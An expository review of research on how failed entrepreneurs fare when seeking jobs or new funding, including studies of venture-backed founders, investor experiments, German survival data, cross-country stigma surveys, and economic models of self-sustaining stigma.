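Botelho, Fehder and Miric (2023), in *Moving Forward or Falling Back*, suggest that studies of former founders may contradict each other partly because they cover different populations. The Belgian owners and the American founders do differ greatly. Anyone who lived for three months on freelance income could enter the Belgian sample. Among the American founders, 70% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, 23% had an MBA and 16% had a doctorate, and their most common job before founding was vice president.

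All the American founders had also persuaded professional investors to back them. *Failing Just Fine* suggests that this may explain much of the premium. Investors turn down most of the people who approach them and lose their own fund's money when they choose badly, so an employer can treat the investment as a sign that somebody examined the founder closely and was impressed. The founder earned that credential before the company failed and keeps it afterwards. By the study's count, more than three-quarters of venture-backed companies fail, so an employer who knows the odds has little reason to hold a failure against the founder. A shopkeeper who closes a shop usually has no such endorsement, and the closure may be the only thing an employer knows about the business. In research, the nearest equivalent is a competitive grant or fellowship, which a person also wins before anyone knows the result.

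If employers do read venture funding this way, it should help founders with few other credentials the most, and it did. Founders' lead over their matched peers was about 0.8 years smaller for those with an elite college degree and about 1.5 years smaller for those with an MBA.

Among failed founders, those whose investors included one of the most active venture firms gained 2.55 years of seniority and the others gained 2.45, a difference well within the range of chance. This does not support another prediction, that money from a leading venture firm should be a better credential than money from an obscure one. Employers may not know one venture firm from another, or the number of companies a firm has backed may be a poor measure of its reputation. The funding may also matter less to employers than the researchers suppose.

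Founders may instead have learned things at their companies that made them more valuable to employers, or met people who later hired them. These explanations are hard to separate in the case of David Bloom, whom Alsever interviewed. Bloom left a job as a product director at American Express to start an e-commerce software company, which raised $2.5 million from investors including Google, grew to 40 employees and then shut down. He became a vice president at Dow Jones on nearly double his previous salary. Bloom credits the range of skills he picked up, and says most hiring managers don't mind a failure if the founder is honest about it. But Dow Jones could also see that he had worked at American Express and that Google had backed him. And a magazine article about the benefits of failure is unlikely to feature founders who struggled to find work.

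None of these studies compares founders who only just obtained venture funding with founders who only just missed it. That would be a fairer test, since the two groups should be about equally able. If the funded founders got better jobs after failing, employers must value either the funding itself or what founders learned by spending it.

A startup's growth may also help its founder get a better job afterwards, though perhaps less so for women. Botelho, Fehder and Miric used LinkedIn data on 47,087 Americans who had founded a company and then returned to work at an established one. They sorted jobs into four levels, from entry-level posts to the most senior executives, and compared each person's level before and after founding a company. Men were up to 23% more likely than similar women to return at a higher level, and 17% less likely to return at a lower one. Men's advantage in moving up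 was substantial among founders whose startups had grown significantly, which suggests that employers gave men more credit for the same achievement. Women did better at firms that already employed more women at the level in question.

*Failing Just Fine* found no significant difference of this kind among venture-backed founders. Its sample contained only founders whom investors had chosen, and women who pass that screen may face fewer doubts later. Botelho and colleagues included any founder whose firm had its own LinkedIn page and at least one other employee.

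### Why people who failed can earn more than people who never tried

Even if employers do think less of people who fail, failed founders could still end up ahead of people who never started a company. *Self-Employment as a Career Investment* (Lukyanov, Popov and Lashkery, 2026) models how this could happen. In the model, people's abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and people know their own ability but employers do not. In the first of two periods, each person either takes a job at a fixed wage or attempts an independent project. The project's chance of success equals the person's ability, and it pays nothing if it fails. The result then becomes public and everyone chooses again. Competition forces employers to pay each group of applicants a wage equal to its average ability.

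People in the model dislike risk, so only those with ability above some cutoff attempt the project, and the rest take the job. Someone with an ability of 0.1, for example, would fail nine times in ten and have no income for that period.

With 1,000 people and a cutoff of 0.4, 400 people take jobs, and their average ability is 0.2. The other 600 try the project, and their average ability is 0.7. About 420 of them succeed and 180 fail. Most of the failures come from the lower end of the group, because six in ten people with an ability of 0.4 fail, while hardly anyone close to 1 does. The number of failures at each ability level falls in a straight line from 0.4 to 1, so the average ability of the people who fail is one-third of the way up that range, at 0.6.

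| Group | People | Average ability | Wage in a job afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never tried | 400 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Tried and failed | 180 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Tried and succeeded | 420 | 0.74 | 0.61 |

Failure is bad news here. It lowers an employer's estimate of someone who tried from 0.7 to 0.6. But an average of 0.6 is still three times that of the people who never tried, and the wages reflect it. (The wages in the last two rows, which follow from the model's equations, are below average ability because the most able people carry on working for themselves and don't apply for jobs.)

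Lukyanov and colleagues warn against treating the higher wage as a reward for failing. People who failed differ from people who never tried both in what they did and in how able they were to begin with. In the model, employers pay people who failed more than people who never tried only because less able people don't try. Failing itself lowers the wage from the 0.61 that a success would have earned to 0.55.

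The same process could affect the results in *Failing Just Fine* if people who know they are more capable than their résumés suggest are more willing to start a company. The founders' 2.9-year lead over their peers therefore doesn't prove that employers forgive failure, or that starting a company improved anyone's career.

The model assumes that founders know their own ability precisely. Real founders do not, and if many overestimate it, employers can infer less from the decision to try. The model also assumes that people are as productive working alone as in a job, and that employers care only about ability. The recruiters in the résumé experiments worried about whether a founder would settle in and stay, which would lower wages after both success and failure. Lukyanov and colleagues cite those experiments as a reason not to treat their own wage comparisons as estimates of how self-employment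 affects a career.

In the model, when people give more weight to their future income, more of them attempt a project to have a record to show. The newcomers' ability is just below the old cutoff, so they are less able than the people who were already trying. Average ability falls in every group, and employers pay less after success as well as after failure, which bears directly on any attempt to make failure less harmful to people's careers. If the cutoff dropped from 0.4 to 0.2, the average ability of people who tried and failed would fall from 0.6 to 0.47. If everyone tried, it would be 0.33, well below the whole population's average of 0.5, because trying would no longer be a sign of ability that offset the failure.

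## Raising money again after a failure

Some failed founders look for investors instead of a job. Recruiters fear that a former founder will leave to start another company. Investors would be funding that new company, so they worry instead that someone who has failed once will fail again.

### How repeat founders perform

*Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010) measured how often founders with venture capital raise money again after a failure. The sample was 8,753 founders from a commercial database of venture-backed companies first funded up to 2000. A company counted as a success if it had gone public, or filed to do so, by the end of 2007. Anything else counted as a failure, even a profitable sale, so some of these failed founders had made money for their investors. The results were similar when sales for more than $50 million also counted as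 successes.

Of these founders, 708 started at least one more venture-backed company. Gompers and colleagues adjusted for each company's age, stage, industry, location and year, and for how experienced its investors were. After these adjustments, founders who had failed before had a 21.8% chance of success, only slightly above the 20.9% for first-time founders. Those who had succeeded before had a 30.3% chance.

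The earlier arithmetic on long shots predicts this pattern. A candidate who has succeeded at a long shot has an 80% chance of being able. If able candidates succeed at 20% of long shots and others at 5%, this candidate has a 17% chance of succeeding at another. The chance is about 12% for a candidate who has failed and 12.5% for a newcomer.

| Founder's record | Long-shot example | Each founder counted | Each company counted | Companies with the same venture firm |
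|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded before | 17% | 30.3% | 30.7% | 28.9% |
| Failed before | 12% | 21.8% | 21.3% | 18.7% |
| First company | 12.5% | 20.9% | 17.1% | 17.5% |

Gompers and colleagues counted each company once, however many founders it had, and found that companies with a previously failed founder did about four points better than those with only first-time founders. But when they compared companies backed by the same venture firm, the advantage shrank to about one point, well within the range of chance. So some of the four-point advantage probably reflects which venture firms back repeat founders.

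### Only some founders get a second chance

The match with the long-shot example does not prove that failure is weak evidence about a founder, because a failed founder's second company appears in the data only if a venture firm funded it. In the published figures, about 7% of founders whose first company failed went on to start another venture-backed company, compared with about 12% of those whose first company succeeded. Gompers and colleagues suspect that investors turned away the worst of the failed founders. If investors backed anyone who seemed to have a one-in-five chance of success, whatever their record, the failed founders they chose would do about as well as newcomers, even if failed founders in general were much worse.

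A rough calculation suggests that investors did some screening. If every founder tried again with the same ability and help as before, second attempts would succeed as often as first ones, 20.9% of the time. If the founders who had succeeded did so again 30.3% of the time, those who had failed would have to succeed about 18.4% of the time to keep that average. The failed founders who raised money succeeded three percentage points more often than that. Investors may have picked the better ones, or the founders may have learned from failing. The difference could also be chance, since the estimate for failed founders has a standard error of nearly two points.

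The similar success rates of failed founders and newcomers are more informative about the investors. If venture firms had been rejecting failed founders who were better bets than the newcomers they funded, the few failed founders they did fund should have done clearly better than the newcomers. The founder-by-founder figures show little sign of this. This is only a rough test, because investors could treat borderline cases unfairly without changing the averages much.

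Investors also did not always know how the first company would turn out. On average, founders started their second company a little over five years after the first, and some companies take longer than that to go public or collapse. Some founders the researchers counted as failed may have raised money for their second company while the first still looked promising.

Failed founders who got funded again do not seem to have accepted a lower price for their shares. After adjusting for differences between companies, Gompers and colleagues found no significant difference in valuation between repeat founders' companies and newcomers' companies, whether the repeat founders had previously succeeded or failed. Repeat founders also raised their first venture money about a year earlier in the company's life than newcomers did. The researchers could not see the other terms, such as how much control the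 investors demanded.

### Timing and reputation

Gompers and colleagues also asked why founders who succeed once tend to succeed again. A founder can succeed by entering a promising industry at the right moment. Of the computer startups founded in 1983, 52% went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. The researchers measured how well a founder had timed the first company by the success rate of other companies from the same industry and year. They treated any success beyond that rate as a sign of how well the founder had managed the company, although it would also reflect the quality of the idea and luck.

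Both measures predicted how the next company would do. Founders whose first company began in an industry and year more favourable than three-quarters of the others had a 30.5% chance of succeeding with their next one, compared with 23.7% for those who started in one less favourable than three-quarters. The equivalent figures for management were 30.5% and 23.4%.

Gompers and colleagues argue that good timing is a skill rather than luck, because founders who timed their first company well tended to time the next one well too. The evidence is fairly weak. About 61% of second companies were in the same industry as the first, so a founder who stayed in biotechnology through a good decade could appear skilled at timing. When the researchers allowed for both the industry and the year of the second company, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

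Founders who had timed their first company well also tended to do better with their next one than others in the same industry and year. But managing the first company well did not predict good timing later, so Gompers and colleagues doubt that a single talent explains both. They suggest that reputation plays a part. A startup needs engineers, suppliers and customers, and each may hesitate to commit until the others have. If the founder has already had a success, people expect the new company to survive and are more willing to join it or buy from it, which makes it more likely to survive. This could happen even if the first success was pure luck.

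If reputation works this way, the nine-point gap between successful and failed founders exaggerates the difference in their ability, because part of the gap comes from other people acting on the founders' records.

The investor's experience mattered a good deal for founders without a previous success. Failed founders had a 25.9% chance of succeeding when backed by a more experienced venture firm, and 17.7% with a less experienced one. For first-time founders the figures were 20.9% and 14.3%. For founders who had already succeeded, the investor's experience made almost no difference (32.2% and 31.6%). Experienced firms may be better at recognising able founders who have failed, or at helping them hire and find customers, and founders with a public success need less of both.

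Founders also did better when one of the firms that had backed their previous company invested again. The advantage was about nine points, only just statistically significant, and it seems to have been as large for failed founders as for successful ones. An investor who watched a company fail can judge better than an outsider whether the founder was to blame. But only 23% of later companies received money from a firm that had backed the founder before.

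### What would-be investors do with a failure

Venture firms meet the founders they fund and learn things about them that no database records. Zunino and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a founder and varying only what investors knew. They adapted a real crowdfunding proposal, which sought £350,000 for a fifth of the company, and showed it to people they had recruited online and screened for investment experience. The proposal described the business and the team, and included a page of investors' questions and the founder's answers.

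In one answer, the founder explained what had happened to their previous startup, a company in the restaurant business. In two versions it had sold for 11 times the money invested, and in two others it had gone out of business. In one version of each pair, the founder added that their work there had earned them a place on *Forbes* magazine's "30 Under 30" list of promising entrepreneurs. A fifth version presented a first-time founder. Each participant saw one version, chosen at random, rated the opportunity and stated how much they would invest.

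The first experiment recruited 627 people and kept 269 after removing those who failed checks on their attention, their answers or the time they took. (Including them did not change the results.) A second experiment, with 140 people, dealt with the possibility that investors simply like to know more about a founder. Here the founders without the award wrote a passage of similar length about their passion and commitment, which anyone could claim. These are the average investments that the published estimates imply:

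| Founder's record | First experiment, no award | First experiment, award | Second experiment, no award | Second experiment, award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded before | £757 | £555 | £2,163 | £1,146 |
| Failed before | £297 | £925 | £799 | £1,542 |
| First company | £556 | – | – | – |

Without the award, failure cut the average investment by 61% in the first experiment and 63% in the second. With it, failed founders attracted no less money than successful ones. Zunino and colleagues conclude that these investors gave failed founders less because they doubted the founders' skill, not because they had a fixed aversion to failure. They stopped doing so once they had good evidence of skill, but a statement of passion did not have the same effect.

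The pattern is persuasive, but the experiments measured it imprecisely. Successful founders attracted less money with the award than without it, which makes little sense unless chance strongly affected the averages. That drop also inflates the main result, because Zunino and colleagues tested whether the award helped failed founders more than successful ones. For failed founders alone, the award was worth about £630 in the first experiment and £740 in the second. The ratings also fit the pattern less clearly than the money did. In the first experiment, failure lowered the opportunity's rating by 0.34 points on a five-point scale, and about half of that penalty remained when the founder had the award. The remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance, but a sample of this size could easily miss a real one.

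Failed founders without the award attracted a little over half as much money as first-time founders (£297 against £556), a wider gap than there would be if people judged long shots fairly. But the gap is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it may be due to chance. The money was also hypothetical, and people may be more generous with hypothetical money than with their own.

### Bad luck is a weaker defence than skill

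In a third experiment, with 130 people, Zunino and colleagues tested whether investors overlook a failure caused by misfortune. Instead of mentioning an award, some failed founders explained that an outbreak of E. coli food poisoning had spread through restaurants and suddenly damaged the business. The explanation made no statistically significant difference to the ratings or the money.

The researchers had expected this. An outbreak hurts the companies of skilled and unskilled founders alike, so it is evidence that a founder was unlucky, but not that the founder is skilled. Such an excuse can at most restore the estimate of the founder's ability to what it was before the failure. In the long-shot example, proof that luck alone caused the failure would raise the estimated chance that the candidate is able only from 46% back to 50%, whereas an award that only able people win would raise it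 to 100%.

However, the experiment was too small to show that excuses are useless. Failed founders who mentioned the outbreak scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who did not, while the penalty for failure was 0.9 points. The second and third experiments also report identical results for founders who offered neither an award nor an excuse. The two experiments seem to have shared the participants behind those results, so together they confirm the penalty only once.

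Startup lenders may respond to how a founder explains a past failure as well as to the failure itself. *A metric-conjoint experiment on crowd lenders' responses to failure attributions of entrepreneurs* (2026) studied crowdlending, in which members of the public lend to companies online for interest. Its 78 German participants each rated 32 startup profiles by how willing they were to invest, on a seven-point scale. Every founder had failed before, and the profiles differed in the company's mission and how the founder explained the failure.

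Saying that the cause of the failure would not recur raised willingness to invest the most, by 0.68 points. Saying that the founder could have prevented the failure raised it by 0.21 points. Admitting to a preventable mistake added about half a point when the founder also said it would not happen again, but had no effect or a slightly negative one when the founder said such failures were unavoidable. Lenders apparently preferred founders who had made a mistake and corrected it to founders who could not have prevented the failure.

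This does not contradict the finding on luck, since a lender who hears that a failure was beyond the founder's control learns nothing good about the founder. But anyone can promise not to repeat a mistake, and a lender on a real platform might trust that promise less than the participants did, only five of whom had ever invested in a crowdfunding project. No profile described a founder who had succeeded or was starting out, so the experiment shows which explanations work best after a failure, but not how much the failure itself reduces a founder's chances of raising money.

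### Failed founders in Germany

Outside venture capital, failed founders do seem to fare worse the second time. In *A second chance for failed entrepreneurs*, Gottschalk and Müller (2022) compared 1,372 German startups whose founders had previously failed with 8,285 whose founders were new to business. The data came from a large survey of startups founded between 2005 and 2015 in nearly every industry. The study counted founders as having failed if their previous business went bankrupt or closed, and about four in five of the failures were closures without bankruptcy. It left out companies with several founders, because the survey did not show which of them had failed before.

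About 67% of the newcomers' businesses survived more than seven years, compared with 52% of those whose founders had failed before. The groups also differed in other ways; for example, the failed founders were older and more likely to start software companies. After controlling for factors including education, experience, industry, funding and local unemployment, Gottschalk and Müller found that a failed founder's business was still 3.8 percentage points less likely to survive each year. For founders with an earlier bankruptcy, the gap was more than six points.

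Closing a business quickly can be a sign of good judgment, since a founder who has wasted years on one hopeless company may have learned to give up sooner on the next. That could explain about half of the gap, which came from voluntary closures, but it is a poor explanation for the other half, which came from bankruptcies. The failed founders also don't seem to have been people who couldn't find a job. Only 17% said they had started the new business for lack of an alternative, a slightly smaller share than among newcomers.

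Gottschalk and Müller had expected the opposite result, because founders should learn from failure and most of the economic models they reviewed predict that only the more talented will try again. They conclude that failed founders who start another company in Germany probably have below-average talent for business, and that what these founders learn from failing doesn't make up for it. Overconfidence could explain why they try again. The researchers cite earlier work that found failed founders remain as optimistic as before.

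The survey has no direct measure of talent, though, and Gottschalk and Müller acknowledge they cannot separate it from learning. Lack of money is another possible explanation. In their first year, 22% of the failed founders had trouble financing the business, compared with 16% of newcomers, and only 20% received public funding, compared with 32%. Gottschalk and Müller think investors may have treated the past failure as a warning. If so, some of the second businesses may have closed because investors expected them to fail and withheld money. The researchers' estimates account for financing problems, but only through a yes-or-no answer, which cannot fully capture how short of money a business was.

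### Why the German and venture-capital results differ

Different definitions of success explain some of the difference. Gompers and colleagues count a venture-backed company as a failure if it is still trading after seven years but hasn't gone public, while a German business in the same position counts as a survivor. Screening probably matters too, because a venture-backed founder has to persuade professional investors before trying again, whereas anyone in Germany can open another small business with their own savings.

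The results would probably differ even without screening, because surviving for a few years is much easier than going public. In the earlier safe-project example, a newcomer has a 75% chance of success, while somebody who has failed once has a 66% chance at the next attempt. The German gap is in the same direction but larger.

Many governments, encouraged by the European Commission, have tried to make it easier for failed founders to start again, partly on the theory that they will do better the second time. Since the German founders did worse on average, Gottschalk and Müller see no case for helping all of them and would prefer that governments find and support the most promising. They accept that some failed founders are very able, and mention Travis Kalanick, who had failed before he co-founded Uber.

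A targeted policy needs someone who can tell which failed founders are promising. The venture capital figures suggest that experienced investors, and those who have worked with the founder before, may be able to. An official who sees only a bankruptcy record would find it much harder.

The German averages also leave out founders who failed and did not try again. Gottschalk and Müller cite research showing that some former founders stay away from business despite good prospects. If a second-chance policy brought those people back, they could do better than the founders who returned without encouragement.

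## Why failure carries more stigma in some countries

Governments in Europe and Japan have long believed that their countries treat failed founders more harshly than the United States does, and have fewer startups as a result. *The Stigma of Failure* (Burchell and Hughes, 2006) quotes a 1999 Japanese white paper that attributes America's many new companies partly to a culture that gives people a second chance. It also quotes a European Commission complaint from 2000 that Europe is often reluctant to give one. Surveys of public attitudes support only part of what these governments believe.

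### What people say about failure

The best-known figures come from the Global Entrepreneurship Monitor (GEM), an international survey that asks adults whether fear of failure would stop them from starting a business. Across about 50 economies, the share who said yes rose from 44% in 2019 to 49% in 2024, according to the Enterprise Research Centre's *Entrepreneurship Fear of Failure on the Rise*. In recent rounds the American figure was 42%, and GEM's *Significant increase in German early stage entrepreneurship, according to latest national report* puts the German figure at 49%.

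A gap of seven points is small for two countries with such different reputations. The gap was much larger in an Amway survey with a differently worded question, reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *The race to be a start-up nation*. In that survey, 74% of Americans but only 19% of Germans said they were willing to risk failure in starting a business. Someone can be willing to take a risk and still fear it, so both results could be right. Fear doesn't stop everyone, as nearly one in five American adults is starting or running a young business, according to Global Entrepreneurship Monitor's *GEM USA Report 2025/2026*.

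Survey results also depend on who answers. Chronicle.lu (2026) reported that fear of failure put off 42% of people in Luxembourg, but the figure covered only those who saw good business opportunities. A measure like this leaves out people who are too afraid of failure to look for an opportunity.

Fear of failure is also different from fear of stigma. For *Entrepreneurship in the EU and beyond*, the European Commission surveyed more than 42,000 people in 40 countries in 2012, asking which two risks would worry them most if they started a business. In the EU, 43% chose bankruptcy, 37% losing their home or property and 33% an irregular income. Only 15% chose the possibility of a personal failure. Most of the fear seems to be about money, though bankruptcy can bring shame as well as debt.

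In the same survey, fear of bankruptcy was a poor predictor of willingness to start a business. Romanians were the most likely in the EU to fear bankruptcy (56%) and Finns the least likely (23%). Yet 54% of Romanians said they would start a business if they inherited a large sum, compared with 6% of Finns. People who don't intend to start a company have little reason to worry about it going bankrupt.

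In the EU, 82% of people agreed that founders who had failed should get a second chance, but agreeing committed them to nothing, and the question did not specify who should provide the money. Half also agreed that nobody should start a business if it might fail, although any business might fail. ScanBalt's *Eurobarometer Poll* reports an older survey in which half of Europeans but only a third of Americans said they would not start a business that was likely to fail.

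Burchell and Hughes separated tolerance for the risk of failing from willingness to give people who had failed a second chance, using answers from 9,500 people in 19 economies in 2002. Americans were relatively relaxed about the risk but relatively unwilling to give second chances. The difference on second chances was small, with the EU scoring 74 and the United States 73 on an index of agreement from 0 to 100. If Americans are unusual, it is because they encourage people to take the risk rather than because they are more forgiving of failure.

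Burchell and Hughes also found that economies grew faster where people were more willing to give second chances, but found no such link for risk tolerance. They studied only 19 economies, so this is weak evidence that forgiveness causes growth. People may be more forgiving when their economy is doing well.

### What people do

Differences between countries look large or small depending on whether the measure is what people would like to do, what they have recently begun, or what they already own. The first two rows of this table come from the European Commission's survey, and the rest come from Burchell and Hughes.

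| | United States | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would set up a company if they had the means, 2012 | 56% | 40% | 29% |
| Would neither set one up nor take one over, 2012 | 6% | 15% | 47% |
| Starting or running a new business, 2000–2004 average | 12.4% | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Self-employed or owning a business, 2002 | 9.5% | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| Self-employed or owning a business, 1972 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 12.5% |

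In 2002 the three countries had almost the same share of business owners, though Japan had been well ahead thirty years earlier. A deep-rooted dislike of failure can't easily explain Japan's fall, which happened mostly in the 1990s. Japanese survey answers also change too fast to measure something deep-rooted. The share who did not want to set up or take over a company rose by 22 percentage points between 2009 and 2012.

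Burchell and Hughes compared business registers in ten rich countries and found that the United States had the highest rate of new firms. But surveys of intentions exaggerate this lead. In 2004, 28% of Americans and 15% of people in the EU were thinking about starting a business, but only 4% and 2% had started one in the past three years and still had it. More people in the EU had a business over three years old (5%, compared with 3% of Americans), apparently because more of the Americans who start a business later give it up.

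### Failed founders in 23 countries

These figures don't measure what happens to people after they fail. *Stigma and Business Failure* (Simmons, Wiklund and Levie, 2014) used GEM interviews with 2,607 people in 23 countries who had closed or left a business within the past year because of competition, poor sales, trouble with finance or similar problems. It excluded anyone who had sold their business, retired or left for something better. About 24% of the founders were already trying again, either on their own or with a new venture for an employer, and 16% expected to start a business within three years.

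The study measured a country's stigma by how strongly its people disagreed that failed founders should get a second chance, on a scale from −2 to 2. It measured disclosure by a World Bank rating of how much information credit registries hold about people and firms. A one-point rise in stigma roughly halved the odds that a failed founder had already tried again, and the odds fell further where registries held more information. This makes sense because a bad reputation does more harm when people can look it up.

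However, a one-point difference between countries is very large. The gap between the EU and the United States in 2002 would be about 0.04 points on this scale.

Simmons and colleagues also estimated that founders in high-stigma countries were more likely to plan a later return where records were detailed. They had predicted that founders in these countries would delay where records were thin. The founders may have been waiting for old entries to expire or matter less. If shame alone had driven them out, they would have had no reason to plan a return.

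The statistical models explain only about 5% of the variation in who tried again, and founders who believed they had the skills to start a business had about twice the odds of trying again as those who did not. With data from 23 countries, it is also hard to separate stigma from the other differences between countries. A detailed credit registry could help an honest founder, because it records debts repaid as well as debts unpaid. Better evidence that disclosure matters comes from France. *Entrepreneurship and Information on Past Failures* (Cahn, Girotti and Landier, 2017) found that failed managers there became more likely to start again after the authorities stopped flagging them to banks.

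### How stigma can sustain itself

Stigma could differ between two countries even if their laws, wealth and people were the same, as Landier shows with a model in *Essays on entrepreneurship, venture capital and innovation*, a 2002 MIT doctoral thesis. Founders in the model learn privately how their project is going, then either continue with it or abandon it and raise money for a new one. Investors see that a founder has stopped but not why, so they set their terms according to how able they think such founders are on average. That average depends on which founders decide to stop.

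Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 100 able founders and 100 less able ones, each running a first company. After a year, 40 of the able founders discover that their project is good, 40 that it is mediocre and 20 that it is hopeless. Among the less able, 40 have a mediocre project and 60 a hopeless one. A good project is worth more than £3 million to its founder, a mediocre one is worth £3 million and a hopeless one is worth nothing.

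A founder who stops can start a new company if an investor puts in £1 million. The company will be worth £10 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Able founders succeed half the time and less able ones a tenth of the time. Investors compete, so they take just enough of the company to break even on average.

If the able founders with mediocre projects abandon them, 120 people look for new money: 60 able and 60 less able. Of their new companies, 36 will succeed, or 30%, so the average company is worth £3 million and an investor asks for a third of the company. An able founder's new company is worth £5 million on average, so the founder's remaining two-thirds is worth £3.3 million. This is more than the £3 million from carrying on, so the able founders were right to stop.

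If those founders carry on instead, only people with hopeless projects look for money, and just 20 of those 80 are able. Now 20% of the new companies will succeed, the average one is worth £2 million, and an investor asks for half the company. An able founder who stopped would expect only £2.5 million, so carrying on with the mediocre project is better.

| | Able founders stop early | Able founders carry on |
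|---|---|---|
| People looking for money again | 60 able, 60 less able | 20 able, 60 less able |
| Chance that one of them is able | 50% | 25% |
| Share of the company an investor asks for | One-third | One-half |
| Able founder's expected gain from starting again | £3.3 million | £2.5 million |
| Value of carrying on with a mediocre project | £3 million | £3 million |

Both situations are equilibria, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own behavior. Landier calls the first "experimental" and the second "conservative", and finds that founders also choose riskier projects in the experimental one. In the conservative country, investors' low opinion of founders who have stopped is correct rather than prejudiced, and it stays correct because it discourages able founders from stopping.

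The conservative outcome costs the country £40 million, although investors break even either way. Each of the 40 able founders runs a project worth £3 million, when a new company would be worth £4 million after paying back its cost.

A single small investor can't fix this by offering better terms. Suppose an investor in the conservative country has enough money for ten companies and asks for only a third of each. An able founder who gives up a mediocre project will probably not be among the ten funded, so able founders keep their projects, and the investor loses money on the people who do apply. An investor with enough money to fund everyone who gives up a project, and trusted to keep its promise, could persuade able founders to give up theirs and could break even.

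The example assumes that carrying on with a mediocre project is worth £3 million. Identical countries can end up in different situations only if that value is between £2.5 million and £3.3 million. Below that range, able founders would abandon the project even on bad terms, and above it they would keep it even on good terms.

Some evidence suggests that founders act on news about their projects. Howell, an economist at New York University, studied competitions for new ventures and compared losers who learned how they had ranked with losers who did not. Bad news about their rank made founders about 26% more likely to abandon the venture. But the model also requires able founders to respond more readily to such news in countries where starting again is easier, and Howell's study doesn't test that.

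### Lenders who cannot see what kind of project failed

In Landier's model, able founders stay in mediocre projects to avoid being grouped with failed founders, who have a bad reputation. *Entrepreneurial Risk Choice and Credit Market Equilibria* (Schumacher, Gerling and Kowalik, 2015) reaches a similar result by modelling founders' choice between safe and risky projects. In this model, founders do not know their own ability. Banks can always see how many times a founder has failed, but they can see how risky a project was only if they financed it.

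How much risk a founder should take depends on whether they will get another chance. Suppose a safe project pays an able founder £3 million for certain, and a risky one pays £10 million one time in five and otherwise nothing. The risky project is worth £2 million on average, so a founder with only one chance should choose the safe one. A founder with two chances should try the risky project first and fall back on the safe one if it fails. That plan is worth £4.4 million on average (a 20% chance of £10 million plus an 80% chance of £3 million).

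If banks refuse to lend to anyone who has failed, founders get only one chance, so they choose safe projects. In the model, able founders never fail at safe projects, so anyone who fails must lack ability, and the banks are right to refuse. If banks do lend after a failure, founders start with risky projects. Most failures are then bad luck, and the banks are right to lend. The earlier arithmetic on long shots and safe projects applies to each country separately, because what a failure shows about a founder depends on what people there usually attempt.

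Even a bold founder in the cautious country does better to play safe from the start. If she chose a risky project and failed, her own bank would know that the project had been difficult and would still be willing to lend to her. But every other bank would assume that she had failed at something easy. With no competitor for her business, her own bank could charge so much for the next loan that she would keep almost nothing.

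When every bank can see how risky past projects were, this problem disappears and founders get the financing they should. A register of past interest rates could help, because a bank that charged a low rate presumably thought the project was safe. However, in the 2010 version of their paper, Gerling, Kowalik and Schumacher show that such a register allows the better outcome but doesn't guarantee it, since banks may keep refusing loans out of habit and founders may keep expecting them to. They add that American registers recorded only whether a borrower had succeeded or failed, not the terms of the loan.

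Partial information can also produce more stigma than none. If no bank can see the risk of any project, including those it finances, founders are free to gamble. When the risky project is nearly as valuable as the safe one, they all choose the risky one, and banks that understand this keep lending after failures. This could help explain why disclosure was associated with fewer second attempts in the study by Simmons and colleagues, since a record that someone failed, without a record of what they were attempting, makes the harsher interpretation more likely.

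### Companies that keep their people

The models so far concern founders who want money for another company. In *Entrepreneurship in Equilibrium*, Gromb and Scharfstein (2002) consider founders who want a job, and compare them with managers who run new ventures inside established companies. When a venture fails inside a company, the company knows whether the manager was good and can move good managers to other projects. An investor who backed a single startup has no other job to offer, so even an able founder must look for work elsewhere.

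Invented numbers again make the effect clear. Suppose half of all venture managers are able, and able managers succeed 40% of the time while the others always fail. Among 100 independent founders, 20 succeed and 80 fail, and 30 of those who fail are able. Among 100 managers inside companies, the same 30 able people fail but keep their employment, and the companies let go of the 50 who are not able. (In the model, managers inside companies also try less hard, because failing costs them less.)

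An employer who can tell failed founders from people let go by established companies will hire only the founders, 38% of whom are able. In this version, failed founders are equally able in every country, but their number varies. Where startups are rare, a company that needs a new manager can seldom find a suitable one outside, so it profits from running ventures internally and keeping the good people. Where startups are common, the company can easily hire a failed founder, and keeping its own people matters less. Investors then set up more startups, which keeps the supply of failed founders high.

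Failed founders could struggle to find work even in a country where nobody thinks badly of them, because companies there usually fill the jobs they apply for from within. Researchers running a résumé experiment might mistake this for stigma.

Gromb and Scharfstein also mention a version in which employers cannot tell failed founders from managers whom companies have let go. In this version, a failed founder's reputation does depend on how common startups are. If 10% of ventures are startups, only about 6% of the people looking for work after a failure are able, because the managers who were let go greatly outnumber the founders. If 90% are startups, the figure is 35%. Each additional founder slightly improves the whole group's reputation but has no reason to consider that benefit to others, so a country can end up with too few founders.

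A country that forgives failure can also end up with too many startups. When founders can bargain for good wages in their next job even if their startup fails, they lose less by failing and have less reason to work hard to succeed.

### Whether real countries are stuck

These models prove only that stigma could sustain itself. The evidence on whether it does so in Germany or Japan is limited.

If Landier is right, failed founders in countries with less stigma should be more capable and do better on their second attempt. Failed founders compared better with newcomers in the American venture capital data than in the German survey that Gottschalk and Müller used. This fits the prediction, but investors' screening and the different definitions of success could also explain the difference. A fair test would compare ordinary businesses in both countries, using the same definition of failure.

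Americans also seem to give up their businesses sooner, as we would expect in an experimental equilibrium. But they would also do so if closing a business were cheaper in the US, or if they started worse businesses.

Burchell and Hughes calculate that differences between countries account for about 76% of the variation in business ownership rates over thirty years, and differences between years for almost none. Self-sustaining stigma would keep the differences between countries stable, but so would lasting differences in bankruptcy law, mix of industries or wealth.

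Wealth alone can cause large differences between countries in how many people start businesses. In Ipsos' *Almost three-in-ten citizens globally say they have started a business*, more than half of adults in Peru, Colombia and Mexico said they had started one, compared with 16% in France and 9% in Japan. Many people in poorer countries probably work for themselves because they can't find a good job, so a high rate of new businesses is weak evidence of how those countries treat failure.

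In the surveys, Americans are less willing than Europeans to give second chances, which conflicts with the view that America is simply more forgiving. As Gerling and colleagues note, this should mean more stigma and fewer startups than in Europe, yet the United States has more startups. The models could explain this, because in them the terms that investors and employers offer matter, and public opinion does not. An investor could disapprove of failure in a survey and still fund a failed founder who looked like a good bet.

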